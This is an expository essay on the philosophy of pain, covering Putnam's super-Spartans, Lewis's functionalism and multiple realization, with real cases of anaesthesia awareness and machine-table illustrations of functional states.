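# Multiple realization of pain and the super-Spartan objection

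## Pain and the theories that try to define it

Functionalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists hold that a state is pain, belief, or hunger because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other mental states. On a rough functional definition, pain is the state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically causes distress, a wish for the distress to stop, and wincing or crying out. This pattern of typical causes and effects is the *pain-role*.

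Two objections to such definitions go back to the 1960s. The first is that different physical states might play the pain-role in different creatures, which philosophers call *multiple realization*, and then it is unclear which of those states is pain. The second is that nobody has written out the pain-role in full, so it is unclear how much a state must do to count as pain. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam supplied much of the material for both objections, including the super-Spartans, an imagined people who feel pain but suppress every sign of it except calm verbal reports. David Lewis, another American philosopher, defended a definition of pain by its causal role in papers from 1966 to 1994.

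Pain became the usual test case early on. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, chose it as "our stock example of a mind word", and it suits that role because of how people learn the word. An adult can teach a child the word "red" by pointing to something red, but cannot point to a standard pain, because each person feels only their own. The adult must instead rely heavily on pain's familiar causes and signs, such as a scraped knee, a wince or an "ouch".

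Yet pain is distinct from signs such as wincing, since people hide pains they have and fake pains they lack. It is natural to think of pain as a hidden cause that normally produces these signs. But it would be an unusual hidden cause because, as Putnam pointed out, a man can have severe polio without knowing it but cannot have severe pain without knowing it. Lewis (1980), in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, went further and held that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pains is also a theory of how those states feel.

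### Three theories of what pain is

*Logical behaviourism* is the view that statements about the mind are equivalent to statements about actual or possible behaviour, or at least entail such statements by virtue of their meaning. Putnam traced it to the Vienna positivists of about 1930, who took mathematical logic as their model. Whitehead and Russell had translated statements about numbers into statements about sets, identifying the number two, for example, with the set of all two-membered sets. The behaviourists hoped to translate statements about pain into statements about what people do and would do in the same way. They never carried out the translation, and by the 1960s most sympathizers defended only the weaker claim about entailment.

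Putnam's history is slightly oversimplified. In *The Two Davids and Australian Materialism*, Fisher (2022) reports recent scholarship according to which Rudolf Carnap, the leading Vienna positivist, never thought his equivalences were true by meaning. Fisher adds that the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, the textbook example of a behaviourist, did not extend his behaviourism to sensations and regarded this as a shortcoming. Logical behaviourism about pain is therefore best read as a position that philosophers debate, regardless of exactly who held it. On this view, discovering that a woman is in pain means discovering how she behaves and how she would behave if, say, someone pressed on the sore place, and there is nothing further to find out about her pain.

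The *identity theory* is the view that each type of mental state is a type of physical state, such as a brain state. U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart gave it its best-known form in the 1950s. Fisher explains that their breakthrough was to see that "pain" and the name of a brain state can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. Similarly, people could tell a hot stove from a cold one long before anyone had heard of molecules, and physicists later found that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Philosophers often call the brain state "C-fibres firing". C-fibres are a class of thin nerve fibres, but in these arguments the phrase is mostly a placeholder for whatever state neuroscience identifies. On this view, a woman is in pain exactly when her nervous system is in that state, and her wincing is evidence that it is.

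For a functionalist, the discovery would be that she is in a state that plays the pain-role, meaning one that injury causes and that produces distress, the wish for relief and, if nothing interferes, the complaint. This definition doesn't require the state to be neural. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) called his definition neutral between neural states and "pulsations of ectoplasm". In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975; first published in 1967) likewise allowed that a body and a soul together could have the right organization. He also thought that behaviour is better evidence for a functionalist than for an identity theorist, because similar behaviour in two creatures gives some reason to suspect that their inner states are organized alike, but much weaker reason to suspect that those states are physically alike.

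In the same paper, Putnam imagined two animals with all their motor nerves cut, so that neither has any actual or potential behaviour to speak of. Only one has intact pain fibres, so only that one feels pain when both are injured. A behaviourist cannot point to any difference in outward behaviour to account for this. An identity theorist can look for the brain state they identify with pain, and a functionalist can ask whether the injury still sets off a state that the animal's whole system treats as bad.

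None of this describes how people ordinarily judge that someone is hurt, which is by looking and listening. Putnam did not think this favoured the behaviourist. He argued that how people verify that something is in pain may reveal a good deal about their concept of pain but very little about what pain is. Similarly, people call a stove hot without measuring the molecular energy that makes it hot.

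### Types, tokens, roles and realizers

A *type* is a kind, and a *token* is a particular instance of it. The word "banana" contains three tokens of the letter type "a", and yesterday's headache and today's stubbed toe are two tokens of the type pain. An identity claim about pain can mean either that every token pain is some physical event or other, or that the type pain is itself a physical type. Multiple realization threatens only the second claim, because if a human's pain is one sort of physical event and a Martian's is another, each is still a physical event. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, observed that this threat had led many philosophers to defend only the claim about tokens, a retreat he thought unnecessary.

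In his 1966 paper, Lewis introduced his own view with the example of a cylindrical combination lock for bicycles. He defined the state of being unlocked by two causal facts: setting the combination typically causes the lock to be unlocked, and being unlocked typically causes it to open when gently pulled. A cyclist needs to know only these facts to say whether the lock is unlocked. Someone who takes the lock apart finds a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open at a gentle pull. Since alignment of the slots has the causal role that defines being unlocked, Lewis concluded that they are the same state, "for these locks".

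The causal pattern here is the *role*. The alignment of the slots is its *realizer*, the physical state that plays the role (Lewis usually wrote "occupies", and "occupant" means the same as "realizer"). Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, set out the general form of the argument, which for pain becomes:

- Pain = the state that plays the pain-role (by definition).
- Neural state N = the state that plays the pain-role (by physiology).
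- Therefore pain = neural state N.

The conclusion follows from the transitivity of identity alone. Earlier identity theorists had usually recommended adopting the identity because it made for a simpler theory of the world. On Lewis's account, anyone who accepts the definition of pain and the physiological findings must accept the identity.

Lewis's 1966 argument that pain is physical relies on both the definition and the premise that physics can in principle explain every physical event that has an explanation, without help from anything non-physical. If pain by definition typically causes physical events such as crying out, and only physical things are needed to explain those events, then pain must be physical. The only serious candidates Lewis knew of were neural states.

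The qualification "for these locks" matters because an electronic lock has no discs but can still be unlocked, since it has some other state that plays the same role. The two locks share the property of *having some state or other that plays the role*, but not the alignment of slots. Lewis had already distinguished the state that plays a role from the property of having such a state in 1966, with an example about socks. If his socks are blue, then blue is the colour of his socks. But saying that a curtain is the colour of Lewis's socks is different from saying that it is blue, since he might have worn grey.

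Functionalists disagree about which of the two to call "pain". *Role functionalists* use the word for the shared, higher-level property. As Speaks (2018) puts their view in *Multiple realizability and functionalism*, the property of being in pain is the property of having some state which plays the pain-role. *Realizer functionalists*, of whom Lewis is the chief example, use the word for the state that plays the role, which in the bicycle lock would be the alignment of the slots. The label was introduced later for convenience, and Lewis wrote in 1994 that he had no idea whether he was a functionalist, because people used the word for both positions.

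### Two charges

Lewis defines pain as *the* state that plays the pain-role, and the objection from multiple realization concerns the word "the". If one state plays the role in humans and a different one plays it in octopuses, the phrase seems to pick out nothing. Lewis saw this difficulty. In his 1972 paper, a detective explains a murder by telling a long story about three conspirators, X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other trio, then X is Plum. But if it is equally true of Green, White and Scarlet, Lewis was inclined to say that "X" names nobody, since "there is no such thing as the occupant of a doubly occupied role".

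As Speaks roughly puts it, the multiple realization argument against the identity theory is that different creatures can be in pain without sharing any interesting physical or chemical property, so pain is not identical to any physical or chemical property. The premise is stronger if it means that such creatures actually exist, and weaker if it means only that they could. Identity theorists and realizer functionalists both have to answer the argument. Role functionalists accept it, since the property they call pain is one that physically different creatures can share.

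Every functionalist faces the charge of vagueness about which effects belong to the pain-role, how often a state must have them, and what to say about a state that has only some. Putnam called his own functional hypothesis "admittedly vague", though he thought the brain-state hypothesis was no better off. Lewis held in 1966 that a finite list of conditions would capture the role of any experience, but he did not write out the list for pain. In 1994 he described what he was offering as a recipe for analyses, which left the analyses still to do. The definition would fail to settle what pain is if the pain-role is too loose or too strict, since several states in a single human brain may fit a loose role and perhaps none will fit a very strict one.

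Answering either charge also makes the other harder to answer. If a functionalist defines the role of pain loosely enough for states in octopuses and Martians to fill it, more states within each creature will fill it too. Tightening the definition until only one state fits may exclude creatures that feel pain in unusual ways.

The super-Spartans therefore matter to functionalists, although Putnam invented them to refute behaviourists. If a state must typically cause wincing and crying out to count as pain, then people who never wince or cry out would seem to have no such state, yet by hypothesis they are in pain. Speaks objects that the examples that refute behaviourism seem to refute functionalism too, using Putnam's more extreme version of the case, in which the people suppress even talk of pain.

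Functionalists have more ways to answer the objection than behaviourists do. They define pain partly by its effects on other mental states, such as a desire to scream, which a super-Spartan can have without acting on it. Lewis also included the word "typically" in his definition from the start, to allow for a perfect actor who pretends all his life to have an experience, and for a total paralytic who has experiences but can never show them. These are exceptions to a pattern that holds for most people. Super-Spartans, however, normally suppress their pain behaviour, so a functionalist who relies on "typically" has to say whose typical behaviour counts.

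### The order of the main texts

Putnam read "Brains and Behavior" to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 27 December 1961 and published it in 1965. A note in the published version already sketches his alternative to behaviourism, on which a system has a mental state because of its functional organization, whatever it is made of. Lewis's bicycle lock example appeared in 1966, before Putnam's best-known argument from multiple realization, so it is not a reply to that argument. The two already disagreed, however. Lewis remarks in a footnote that Putnam, writing about machines, had declined to equate a machine's functional states with the corresponding structural states.

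Putnam published his argument against the identity theory in 1967 as "Psychological Predicates", which most readers now know as "The Nature of Mental States". Lewis answered in 1969, in a few pages of a book review. According to the summary in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, his main point was that mental terms may denote different brain states in different species, or even in different individuals. His 1972 paper supplied the theory of meaning behind this reply but mentioned the reply only in a footnote.

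In 1980 Lewis addressed two difficult cases together, which Alter, Howell and Kind describe in *Mad Pain Martian Pain* as pain that does not play its typical causal role and pain in creatures physiologically unlike humans. He restated his whole position in "Reduction of Mind" (1994), but no longer thought that a mental term must name nothing if two states occupy its role. He now said that it might be better to call the term ambiguous.

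## Behaviourism and Putnam's super-Spartans

### Learning and checking the word "pain"

Behaviourism about pain is most persuasive as a view about the word "pain", which people have to learn from one another. Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher whom many count as a behaviourist, described how a child might learn it. The child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations, and later sentences, to use instead of crying. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* explains, Wittgenstein thought that saying "I'm in pain" takes the place of crying, not that "pain" means crying. On his view, saying it is a learned piece of pain behaviour and not a description of something inside the speaker.

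Wittgenstein also imagined that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could go on using the word even if their boxes held different things or some were empty, so the contents don't determine how they use it. Likewise, if "pain" named something that each person knew only from their own case, that thing wouldn't determine how people use the word "pain". But adults teach children to use "pain" correctly, and the behaviourist infers that public signs must be part of its meaning.

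Carl Hempel, a German philosopher allied with the Vienna positivists, based his behaviourism on how people check statements about pain. He held that a statement of temperature means only that thermometers and other instruments would give certain readings. Similarly, he took "Paul has a toothache" to be short for the results of tests, such as that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures and answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong. An attraction of this view is that it explains how a dentist can know that Paul is in pain.

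Hempel's full list of tests was less behaviourist than this sample suggests. Crawford points out in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that it included Paul's blood pressure, digestion and central nervous system processes. Nobody could discover which neural processes accompany toothache by reflecting on the word, so Crawford concludes that Hempel intended his "translations" as empirical findings. Carnap anticipated the super-Spartans in 1938, when he wrote that the known outward symptoms of anger were presumably not necessary for anger, because a person of strong self-control might suppress them. Crawford complains that Putnam cites no positivist who held the view he attributes to them in "Brains and Behavior".

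Putnam himself attacked a weaker view, which he thought many philosophers around 1960 accepted. It combines two claims. The *entailment claim* is that some statements about the mind entail statements about behaviour because of what the mental words mean. The *near-translation claim* is that exact translations between the two kinds of statement may be unavailable, but only for superficial reasons, such as the greater ambiguity of mental words. Putnam found both claims in P. F. Strawson's book *Individuals*, although Strawson told him that he had since given up the entailment claim.

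Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, illustrates how strong an entailment is. Smoke coming out of a house is a good reason to think the house is on fire, but there could be smoke without a fire. If John is a bachelor, however, he must be unmarried. Behaviourists who accept the entailment claim think pain is connected to behaviour in the same way that being a bachelor is connected to being unmarried. Speaks asks his students why an imaginary case should count against a theory of real people, who are not super-Spartans. It counts because an entailment has no possible exceptions, so one coherent exception refutes it. A behaviourist might retreat to the claim that people in pain *normally* wince. A single stoic would not refute that claim, which is presumably why Putnam invented whole communities.

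### Pain as the cause of its symptoms

Putnam thought that, as things are, pains normally cause pain behaviour. He explained this by comparing "pain" to the names of diseases. After researchers discovered the polio virus, doctors said that some patients who had every symptom of polio, but not the virus, had never had polio. The doctors would have contradicted themselves if "polio" had simply meant the set of symptoms. If the discovery had changed the meaning of the word, earlier doctors who said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, because in their sense of the word some cases of polio had other causes. Putnam thought it obvious that they were right.

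Putnam proposed that a good dictionary would define multiple sclerosis as the disease that is normally responsible for some or all of a list of symptoms. This definition allows a patient to have the disease without the symptoms, or the symptoms without the disease, and it leaves open whether the disease has one underlying cause or several. People with multiple sclerosis may even, by definition, normally have some of the symptoms. But statements about the disease still can't be translated into statements about symptoms, because "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". If pain is likewise the cause of wincing and crying out, the near-translation claim is false. The translation doesn't fail because of ambiguity, since even a perfectly precise description of someone's wincing would describe only an effect of the pain.

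The comparison also counts against the entailment claim. Suppose researchers find a virus that causes multiple sclerosis, then learn that it produces quite different symptoms when the average temperature is lower. They can now describe a colder world in which the disease never normally produces the symptoms by which doctors first identified it. Similarly, people may have needed winces and cries to start using the word "pain", but they can now use it to describe beings who never wince. Putnam warned against confusing the preconditions for talking about pain with those for its existence. This is a good reply to the argument from how children learn the word, which concerns only how people come to talk about pain.

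A behaviourist may suggest that a sincere report of pain is part of what being in pain consists in, since this would explain why people can have polio, but not severe pain, without knowing it. Putnam replied that sincerity is itself a state of mind, and that nobody has shown how to construct it out of behaviour. On his account, pain reports have special authority because any situation that a person cannot tell apart from being in pain counts as one in which he is in pain, so nobody can hallucinate pain in the way that people can hallucinate pink elephants.

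### From super-Spartans to X-worlders

In his thought experiments, Putnam removes the usual signs and causes of pain one at a time. The adult super-Spartans have trained for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, even beads of sweat, because their ideology forbids such displays. They dislike pain as much as anyone else, and they admit that hiding it takes a great effort of will. If such people are possible, an adult can be in pain without wincing, groaning or showing any other non-verbal response.

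A behaviourist can reply that super-Spartan children still cry when they are hurt, and that perhaps it makes sense to attribute pain to a species only if its immature members have unlearned pain responses. Putnam doubted that anyone could say what such a response would be in a Martian. Avoidance is the most likely candidate, but creatures also avoid things that disgust, frighten or bore them. He then supposed that after millions of years the super-Spartans begin to have children who are born fully acculturated. The newborns speak the language, know the multiplication table and share their parents' belief that it is important not to show pain. They have unlearned desires to cry out, but they always suppress them, so they show no unlearned pain behaviour. Putnam thought it absurd to deny that they can feel pain.

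Putnam imagined that outsiders convert one adult super-Spartan to their own way of life. The convert begins to wince and groan, and reports that his pains are no more intense than they were before. A behaviourist who insists on unlearned responses would have to say that this one man shows that the whole species has them, so it is now legitimate to attribute pain to all of its members. This has the absurd consequence that if he had never lived, it would have been a mistake to attribute pain to any of them, even though the others would have been no different.

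Putnam also imagined a species whose members feel pain only in the presence of a magnetic field, which does no detectable damage to their bodies or nervous systems. This is a counterexample to the claim that pain entails injury or any of its other usual causes. If the species then adopted the super-Spartan way of life, its members would have pains with none of the normal causes and, apart from verbal reports, none of the normal effects.

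The behaviourist's last resort was to define being in pain as being disposed to make a certain kind of verbal report. Putnam's preliminary objection was that the behaviourist must then say which kind. The usual answer was that pain reports are the ones that replace unlearned crying and wincing, but the acculturated newborns never cried or winced. Putnam waived this objection and described the X-worlders, who have been super-Spartans for so long that they suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know what the word means. In private, an X-worlder may think that his pain is intolerable, that he will scream if it goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his whole family.

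The X-worlders are meant to refute the entailment claim in every form. Putnam concluded that if the story contains no hidden contradiction, no statement about behaviour follows from "X has a pain" by itself, not even one qualified by "normally" or "probably". He accepted that pains cause behaviour, but thought that they do so only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had made a similar point about belief and desire in 1957. Wanting to stay dry will not lead a person to carry an umbrella unless she also believes that it might rain, and that belief is not enough without the desire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Ned Block later traced Putnam's cases to this point, and added that perfect pretenders, who behave exactly as if they were in pain but feel none, show that pain behaviour is not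 sufficient for pain either.

### Testing for hidden pain

A behaviourist might object that nobody could tell X-worlders from people who have never felt pain, so the story is untestable and therefore meaningless, or at least absurd. Putnam thought philosophers were too quick to call hypotheses untestable. A favourite classroom example was the hypothesis that everything doubled in length last night. But if the speed of light did not double too, light would seem this morning to travel at half its old speed. X-worlders' *outward behaviour* would not distinguish them from people who have never felt pain, but an investigator could still examine their brains.

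Putnam's first test is deliberately crude. He supposed that a distinctive electrical spike occurs in human brains whenever people are in pain and at no other time. If the X-worlders are human, scientists can look for these spikes in their brains. The behaviourist will answer that scientists have confirmed the correlation only in normal people, and that there is every reason to think X-worlders are not normal. Putnam conceded that the correlation alone, however carefully checked in normal people, cannot establish that X-worlders feel pain.

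His second test uses imaginary "V-waves", which human brains emit and which scientists have learned to decode into unspoken thoughts. The same decoding scheme works on X-worlders and yields coherent English sentences, including their private complaints about pain. Almost anything could cause a spike, but far fewer things could cause a signal that a fairly simple scheme turns into coherent English. Scientists have also checked in human subjects that the decoded sentences match what people are thinking. Putnam compared this to the discovery of cadmium in the sun. Astronomers infer that it is there from lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check that it produces the same lines there. They rely on a large body of physical theory that fits everything else they observe about the sun.

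The behaviourist can still suggest that the X-worlders are producing fake V-waves to amuse themselves. Putnam allowed that this might be plausible if their brains were very unlike human brains. But suppose their brains are just like ours, and neuroscientists know what a human brain looks like when its owner is hiding a pain. The X-worlders would then have to produce V-waves by some different mechanism, which the behaviourist does not describe and for which there is no evidence. Putnam thought that scientists have to rule out only the reasonable alternatives to a hypothesis, not every alternative that someone can invent.

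A further objection is that Putnam has changed the meaning of "pain" without saying so. He seems to assume that anyone whose brain is in the same state as that of a human in pain must be in pain too. If he would never give up this principle, he is in effect using "pain" to mean either ordinary pain or a matching brain state, and the X-worlders may have "pain" only in the new sense. Putnam replied that the principle is not a definition, because some evidence would make him give it up. Suppose that scientists discovered "W-waves", which come only from X-worlders. When decoded, the W-waves turn out to contain X-worlders' gloating that they feel no pain and that their V-waves have fooled the Earthlings into thinking they are hiding it. Scientists would then doubt that the correlations between brain states and pain found in humans hold for X-worlders. They might even conclude that X-worlders think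 with something other than their brains.

Putnam's replies succeed against the charge of untestability. They also show how much an investigator needs to know before testing for hidden pain, since the theory behind the V-wave test rests on evidence from people who say what they are thinking. The evidence therefore still starts with behaviour, although it does not follow that pain is a kind of behaviour. The V-wave test also has a limitation that Putnam did not discuss. It detects pain by detecting thoughts *about* pain in a language, so it could not detect pain in a silent creature that had no language to think in.

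### Dispositions that never show

Many behaviourists define pain by what people are disposed to do, and someone can have a disposition without ever acting on it. In *Behaviourism*, Stout gives the example of a sugar cube wrapped in cellophane, which is still soluble even though it will not dissolve when dropped into water. Super-Spartans have a reason to repress their pain behaviour, and Stout thinks behaviourism requires only that they would express their pain if that reason lapsed. Putnam's example of the convert supports this view. Putnam introduced the convert as a problem for behaviourists who rely on unlearned responses, but those who rely on dispositions can say that the convert reveals a disposition every super-Spartan already had.

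X-worlders seem to have this disposition too. An X-worlder who thinks he will scream if the pain lasts another minute is thinking about what he is disposed to do. Stout argues that someone with no disposition to behave in a pained way could not have an unbearable pain, since an unbearable pain is one that a person cannot bear stoically. He suggests, more tentatively, that such a person could not be in pain at all, because pain is a state that becomes unbearable in its extreme forms. This last step is doubtful, because "unbearable" may describe how bad a pain feels to someone who still bears it, as Putnam's super-Spartans bear their agonies.

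The reply also creates a problem for the behaviourist, who has to mention mental states to state the disposition. An X-worlder would scream if he no longer *wanted* to hide his pain, or no longer *believed* that screaming was disgraceful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this makes X-worlders harder for behaviourists to explain than people with complete paralysis. A behaviourist can say that a paralysed man would writhe if his spinal cord were intact, which is a purely physical condition, but an effort of will made for ideological reasons has no comparable physical description.

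The dispositional reply saves a connection between pain and behaviour given the person's other mental states, but not a definition of pain in terms of behaviour alone. Crawford notes that Ryle used mental terms freely in his own analyses, so this result would not have troubled him. Functionalists openly accept this dependence on other mental states when they count a desire to scream among pain's effects. Putnam argued that the connection between pain and behaviour is purely a matter of fact, but Rozeboom, in *The Synthetic Significance of Analytic Statements*, remained unconvinced that statements linking mental events to behaviour get no support at all from the meanings of the words.

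Max Hocutt argues in *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* that Putnam attacked a view hardly any behaviourist held, that everyone in a given state of mind behaves in the same obvious way. Behaviourists have usually claimed only that a person's state of mind must make some difference to what that person is disposed to do, and that others could discover this difference. On this view, a Spartan in pain need not moan, so long as he behaves differently when he is in pain from when he is not.

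The original super-Spartans meet this condition, because they will calmly say that they are in pain when, and only when, they are. For X-worlders, the answer depends on which behaviour counts. In their actual behaviour, they try to act exactly the same with pain as without it. Small differences might remain, since suppressing a scream takes effort and might, for example, slow an X-worlder's mental arithmetic. Putnam could stipulate that X-worlders are too skilled for that, but he could not so easily remove the difference that giving up their ideology would make. If two X-worlders gave it up while only one of them was in pain, that one would scream. Without this difference, it would be hard to make sense of the X-worlder's thought that he is about to scream and must not.

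X-worlders as Putnam describes them therefore probably meet Hocutt's condition, although an investigator might have to convert one to find out. But the condition is too weak to define pain. Fear, itching and nausea also make discoverable differences to what people are disposed to do, so a behaviourist would have to say which differences are distinctive of pain. The X-worlders show how hard it is to do this without mentioning other mental states.

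The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "Weather Watchers", who have sensations, beliefs and desires but are constitutionally incapable of any behaviour, and so lack even the dispositions to behave. They move about when young, then literally take root and spend the rest of their lives watching the weather. Stout regards them as a major challenge to behaviourism because they have no suppressed urge that would show itself if circumstances changed. According to Stout, Strawson accepts that such examples beg the question against behaviourists, who will deny that the older Weather Watchers have minds. The example gives people who find the Weather Watchers easy to imagine a reason to reject behaviourism, but it gives committed behaviourists little reason to change their minds.

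### Awake and paralysed during surgery

Surgery provides real cases of pain with few or no outward signs. Anaesthetists often give muscle relaxants, which paralyse the patient without removing consciousness or pain. If the anaesthetic is too weak, the patient can be awake and unable to move. The largest study of such cases, the UK's fifth National Audit Project, collected patients' reports of accidental awareness and compared them with a survey of how many anaesthetics hospitals gave. Cook and Pandit's *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project* describes 300 reports, of which reviewers classed 141 as certain, probable or possible cases. With about 2.8 million general anaesthetics a year, that is roughly one case in 19,600.

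Awareness was much more common when patients were given a muscle relaxant. Including drug errors and cases in intensive care, there were 155 cases among about 1.27 million anaesthetics with a relaxant, or one in 8,200, and 11 among about 1.49 million without one, or one in 135,900. Part of the explanation may be that an unparalysed patient who is too lightly anaesthetized tends to move, so the anaesthetist can give more anaesthetic. If so, anaesthetists rely heavily on behaviour to detect awareness and can easily miss it when a relaxant prevents movement.

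Most of these patients did not report pain, although they were aware. According to SBS's *The distress of waking up under anesthesia*, 18% reported pain and 42% reported being unable to move. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, who wrote the audit's chapter on patients' experiences, found that about half of the patients were distressed at the time, and that distress was particularly likely with sensations of paralysis or pain. The patients who did feel pain are good evidence that a person can be in pain without writhing or crying out, but weaker evidence against a behaviourist like Stout, who can say that they would have screamed if they could.

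NAP5 could count only patients who remembered being awake and told someone. Studies that interview every patient after surgery find one or two cases per thousand, many times the audit's rate. Cook and Pandit could not say whether the patients missing from the audit had found the experience too trivial or too traumatic to report. Interviews also depend on memory, and patients who are conscious under anaesthesia rarely remember it, as the review *General Anesthesia* explains.

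Stout uses this forgetting in an argument that resembles Putnam's. In the imagined operation, the patient receives a drug that paralyses and a drug that erases memory, but nothing that dulls pain. Neither drug alone would remove the pain, and it is hard to see how the two together could, although they may remove every sign that it occurred. Stout suggests that a good test of confidence in some forms of behaviourism is whether one would agree to this operation.

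Researchers can detect some of these hidden episodes with the *isolated forearm technique*. Before giving the relaxant, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm so that the drug does not reach the forearm and hand. The patient can then squeeze the anaesthetist's hand when asked. *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports tests on 260 adults at six sites, done just after doctors inserted a breathing tube. Twelve patients squeezed when asked, and five of them squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned afterwards remembered anything from the operation.

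A later study found a higher rate, with 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 responding. Nearly half of those who responded also confirmed that they were in pain, according to The New Daily's *One out of ten patients respond to commands under general anaesthetic* (2022). University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) adds that nobody remembered the commands. Because a hand can twitch for many reasons, the researchers also read out nonsense statements. Thirteen patients responded only to the command, and four responded only to the nonsense. This difference is only just statistically significant, so some of the squeezes may not have been answers.

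The patients who signalled pain are the closest real counterparts of Putnam's super-Spartans, since they lay still and gave a quiet sign of pain when asked. But a drug had paralysed them, whereas super-Spartans hold still by an effort of will. Paralysis also leaves some bodily signs intact, including sweating, which super-Spartans suppress. In the 2017 study, half of the responders showed signs of sympathetic activation, the bodily stress response that raises the pulse and causes sweating, compared with 2.4% of the other patients.

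Anaesthetists disagree about what the squeezes mean. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that patients with an isolated forearm usually move it only on command and seldom to attract attention. By contrast, lightly anaesthetized patients who have had no relaxant may move when the surgeon cuts, but in two trials with 300 patients in total, none moved on command. Pandit declines to infer from the movements alone that a patient is conscious.

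Pandit also proposes that paralysis itself makes patients more alert. On his theory, the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the muscles and compares it with sensations from the moving body. When a relaxant blocks the movement, the two don't match, and the mismatch rouses the cortex. If he is right, the comparison between a paralysed patient and a sugar cube in cellophane is misleading. Cellophane keeps the water out without changing the sugar, but a relaxant would change the patient's state of mind as well as hide it. Paralysed patients would then be imperfect evidence about what ordinary pain is like without its outward signs.

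### Reading pain from the brain

Putnam's proposal to look inside the head has a partial counterpart in operating theatres. Some anaesthetists use a monitor that converts electrical activity recorded from the scalp into a single number, the *bispectral index*, which falls as anaesthesia deepens. The monitor estimates depth of anaesthesia, not pain, but its track record helps show what a brain signal can establish about someone who cannot speak or move.

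In the 2017 study, monitor readings before the breathing tube went in averaged 54 for patients who later responded to the command and 42 for those who did not. The standard deviations were 20 and 14, so the two groups overlapped a great deal, and a single patient's reading would not have been enough to tell which group they belonged to. Pandit describes a study in which researchers gave muscle relaxants to fully awake volunteers. The index fell as low as 44 in some of them, although values between 55 and 60 are considered to indicate anaesthesia deep enough for surgery. One possible reason is that part of the high-frequency signal comes from muscle activity, which the relaxant suppresses.

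Putnam's behaviourist raised this difficulty about brain spikes. Engineers calibrated the monitor on one range of patients, and the calibration failed for people in the unusual condition of being awake but paralysed. Putnam was right to concede that a correlation found in normal people is not enough by itself. The monitor's failure also shows that "normal" can exclude real patients as well as imaginary X-worlders.

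Researchers who want to measure pain itself usually record brain activity while volunteers receive a painful stimulus, such as heat on the skin, and then train a statistical model to predict how painful the volunteers say it is. Such a model starts in the same position as the spikes because it learns from the volunteers' reports. To apply it to someone who cannot report pain, or who denies being in pain, researchers need further reason to think that this person's brain works in the same way as the volunteers' brains. That reason might come from knowing how the brain produces pain, or from other measurements that agree with the model, much as astronomers rely on physics to read the sun's spectrum.

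The V-waves were so convincing because they yielded coherent sentences that could hardly be due to chance. Neither the monitor nor a model of this kind produces such sentences, and in that respect the isolated forearm comes closer to Putnam's imagined test. A squeeze carries very little information, but a patient can answer a question with it, and researchers can compare it with the response to nonsense. But a squeeze is also behaviour, so the test would not work on an X-worlder, who would keep his hand still.

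## Putnam's argument that pain is a functional state

In "The Nature of Mental States", Putnam developed the alternative to behaviourism that he had only sketched in "Brains and Behavior", proposing that being in pain is a functional state of the whole organism. He presented this as an empirical hypothesis, a rival to the hypothesis that pain is a brain state, and admitted that working out either in detail would be a "Utopian" task.

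Both hypotheses are scientific identity claims, like "light is electromagnetic radiation". The weaker claim that light always accompanies electromagnetic radiation yields the same predictions, but leaves open what light is and why the two occur together. The identity rules out those questions, and Putnam thought that a good theory of pain would rule out similar ones. To choose between the hypotheses, he asked which state is most likely to be present in every creature that is in pain, whatever its species, and in no other creature.

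### Machine tables

Putnam took the idea of a functional state from the theory of computing. A *machine table* is a list of instructions such as "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it produces that output and goes into that state". A Turing machine, the idealized computer that Alan Turing described, follows a table that completely determines each step. In a *probabilistic automaton*, the table gives only the probability of each output and each next state. To model an organism, Putnam replaced the Turing machine's tape with sensory inputs and motor outputs.

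Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* illustrates machine tables with a vending machine that sells Cokes for ten cents. The machine has two states. In its starting state, a dime buys a Coke, while a nickel buys nothing but moves the machine into its other state. From there, a nickel buys a Coke, and a dime buys a Coke with five cents in change. The table describes the two states only by these relations, so the states "can have virtually any natures", as long as they are connected to the coins, the Cokes and each other in the right way.

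A toy robot is a slightly closer analogy to pain. It has a bump plate on its side, an eye that detects whether anyone is nearby, and an arm. The words "settled" and "sore" are only labels for its two states.

| Input | If the robot is settled | If the robot is sore |
|---|---|---|
| A knock | Keep still; become sore | Keep still; stay sore |
| No knock, nobody near | Keep still; stay settled | Rub the spot; become settled |
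| No knock, somebody near | Keep still; stay settled | Keep still; stay sore |

A knock makes the robot sore, and rubbing the spot settles it again. But a sore robot keeps still when someone is near, so the table contains a simple preference for keeping still in company over getting relief. Every probability in this table is 0 or 1. In a probabilistic version, a sore robot with nobody near might rub the spot nine times out of ten and otherwise keep still.

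An engineer could build the robot out of clockwork. A knock pushes down a brass lever, which stays down as long as somebody is near. When nobody is near, a spring swings the arm and lifts the lever. In an electric version, a knock charges a capacitor, which stores the charge until nobody is near. A switch then closes, and the charge drives the arm until the capacitor is empty. Being sore is a lowered lever in the clockwork robot and a charged capacitor in the electric one. Block notes in *What is functionalism* that the same state in a table may be mechanical in one machine and electronic in another.

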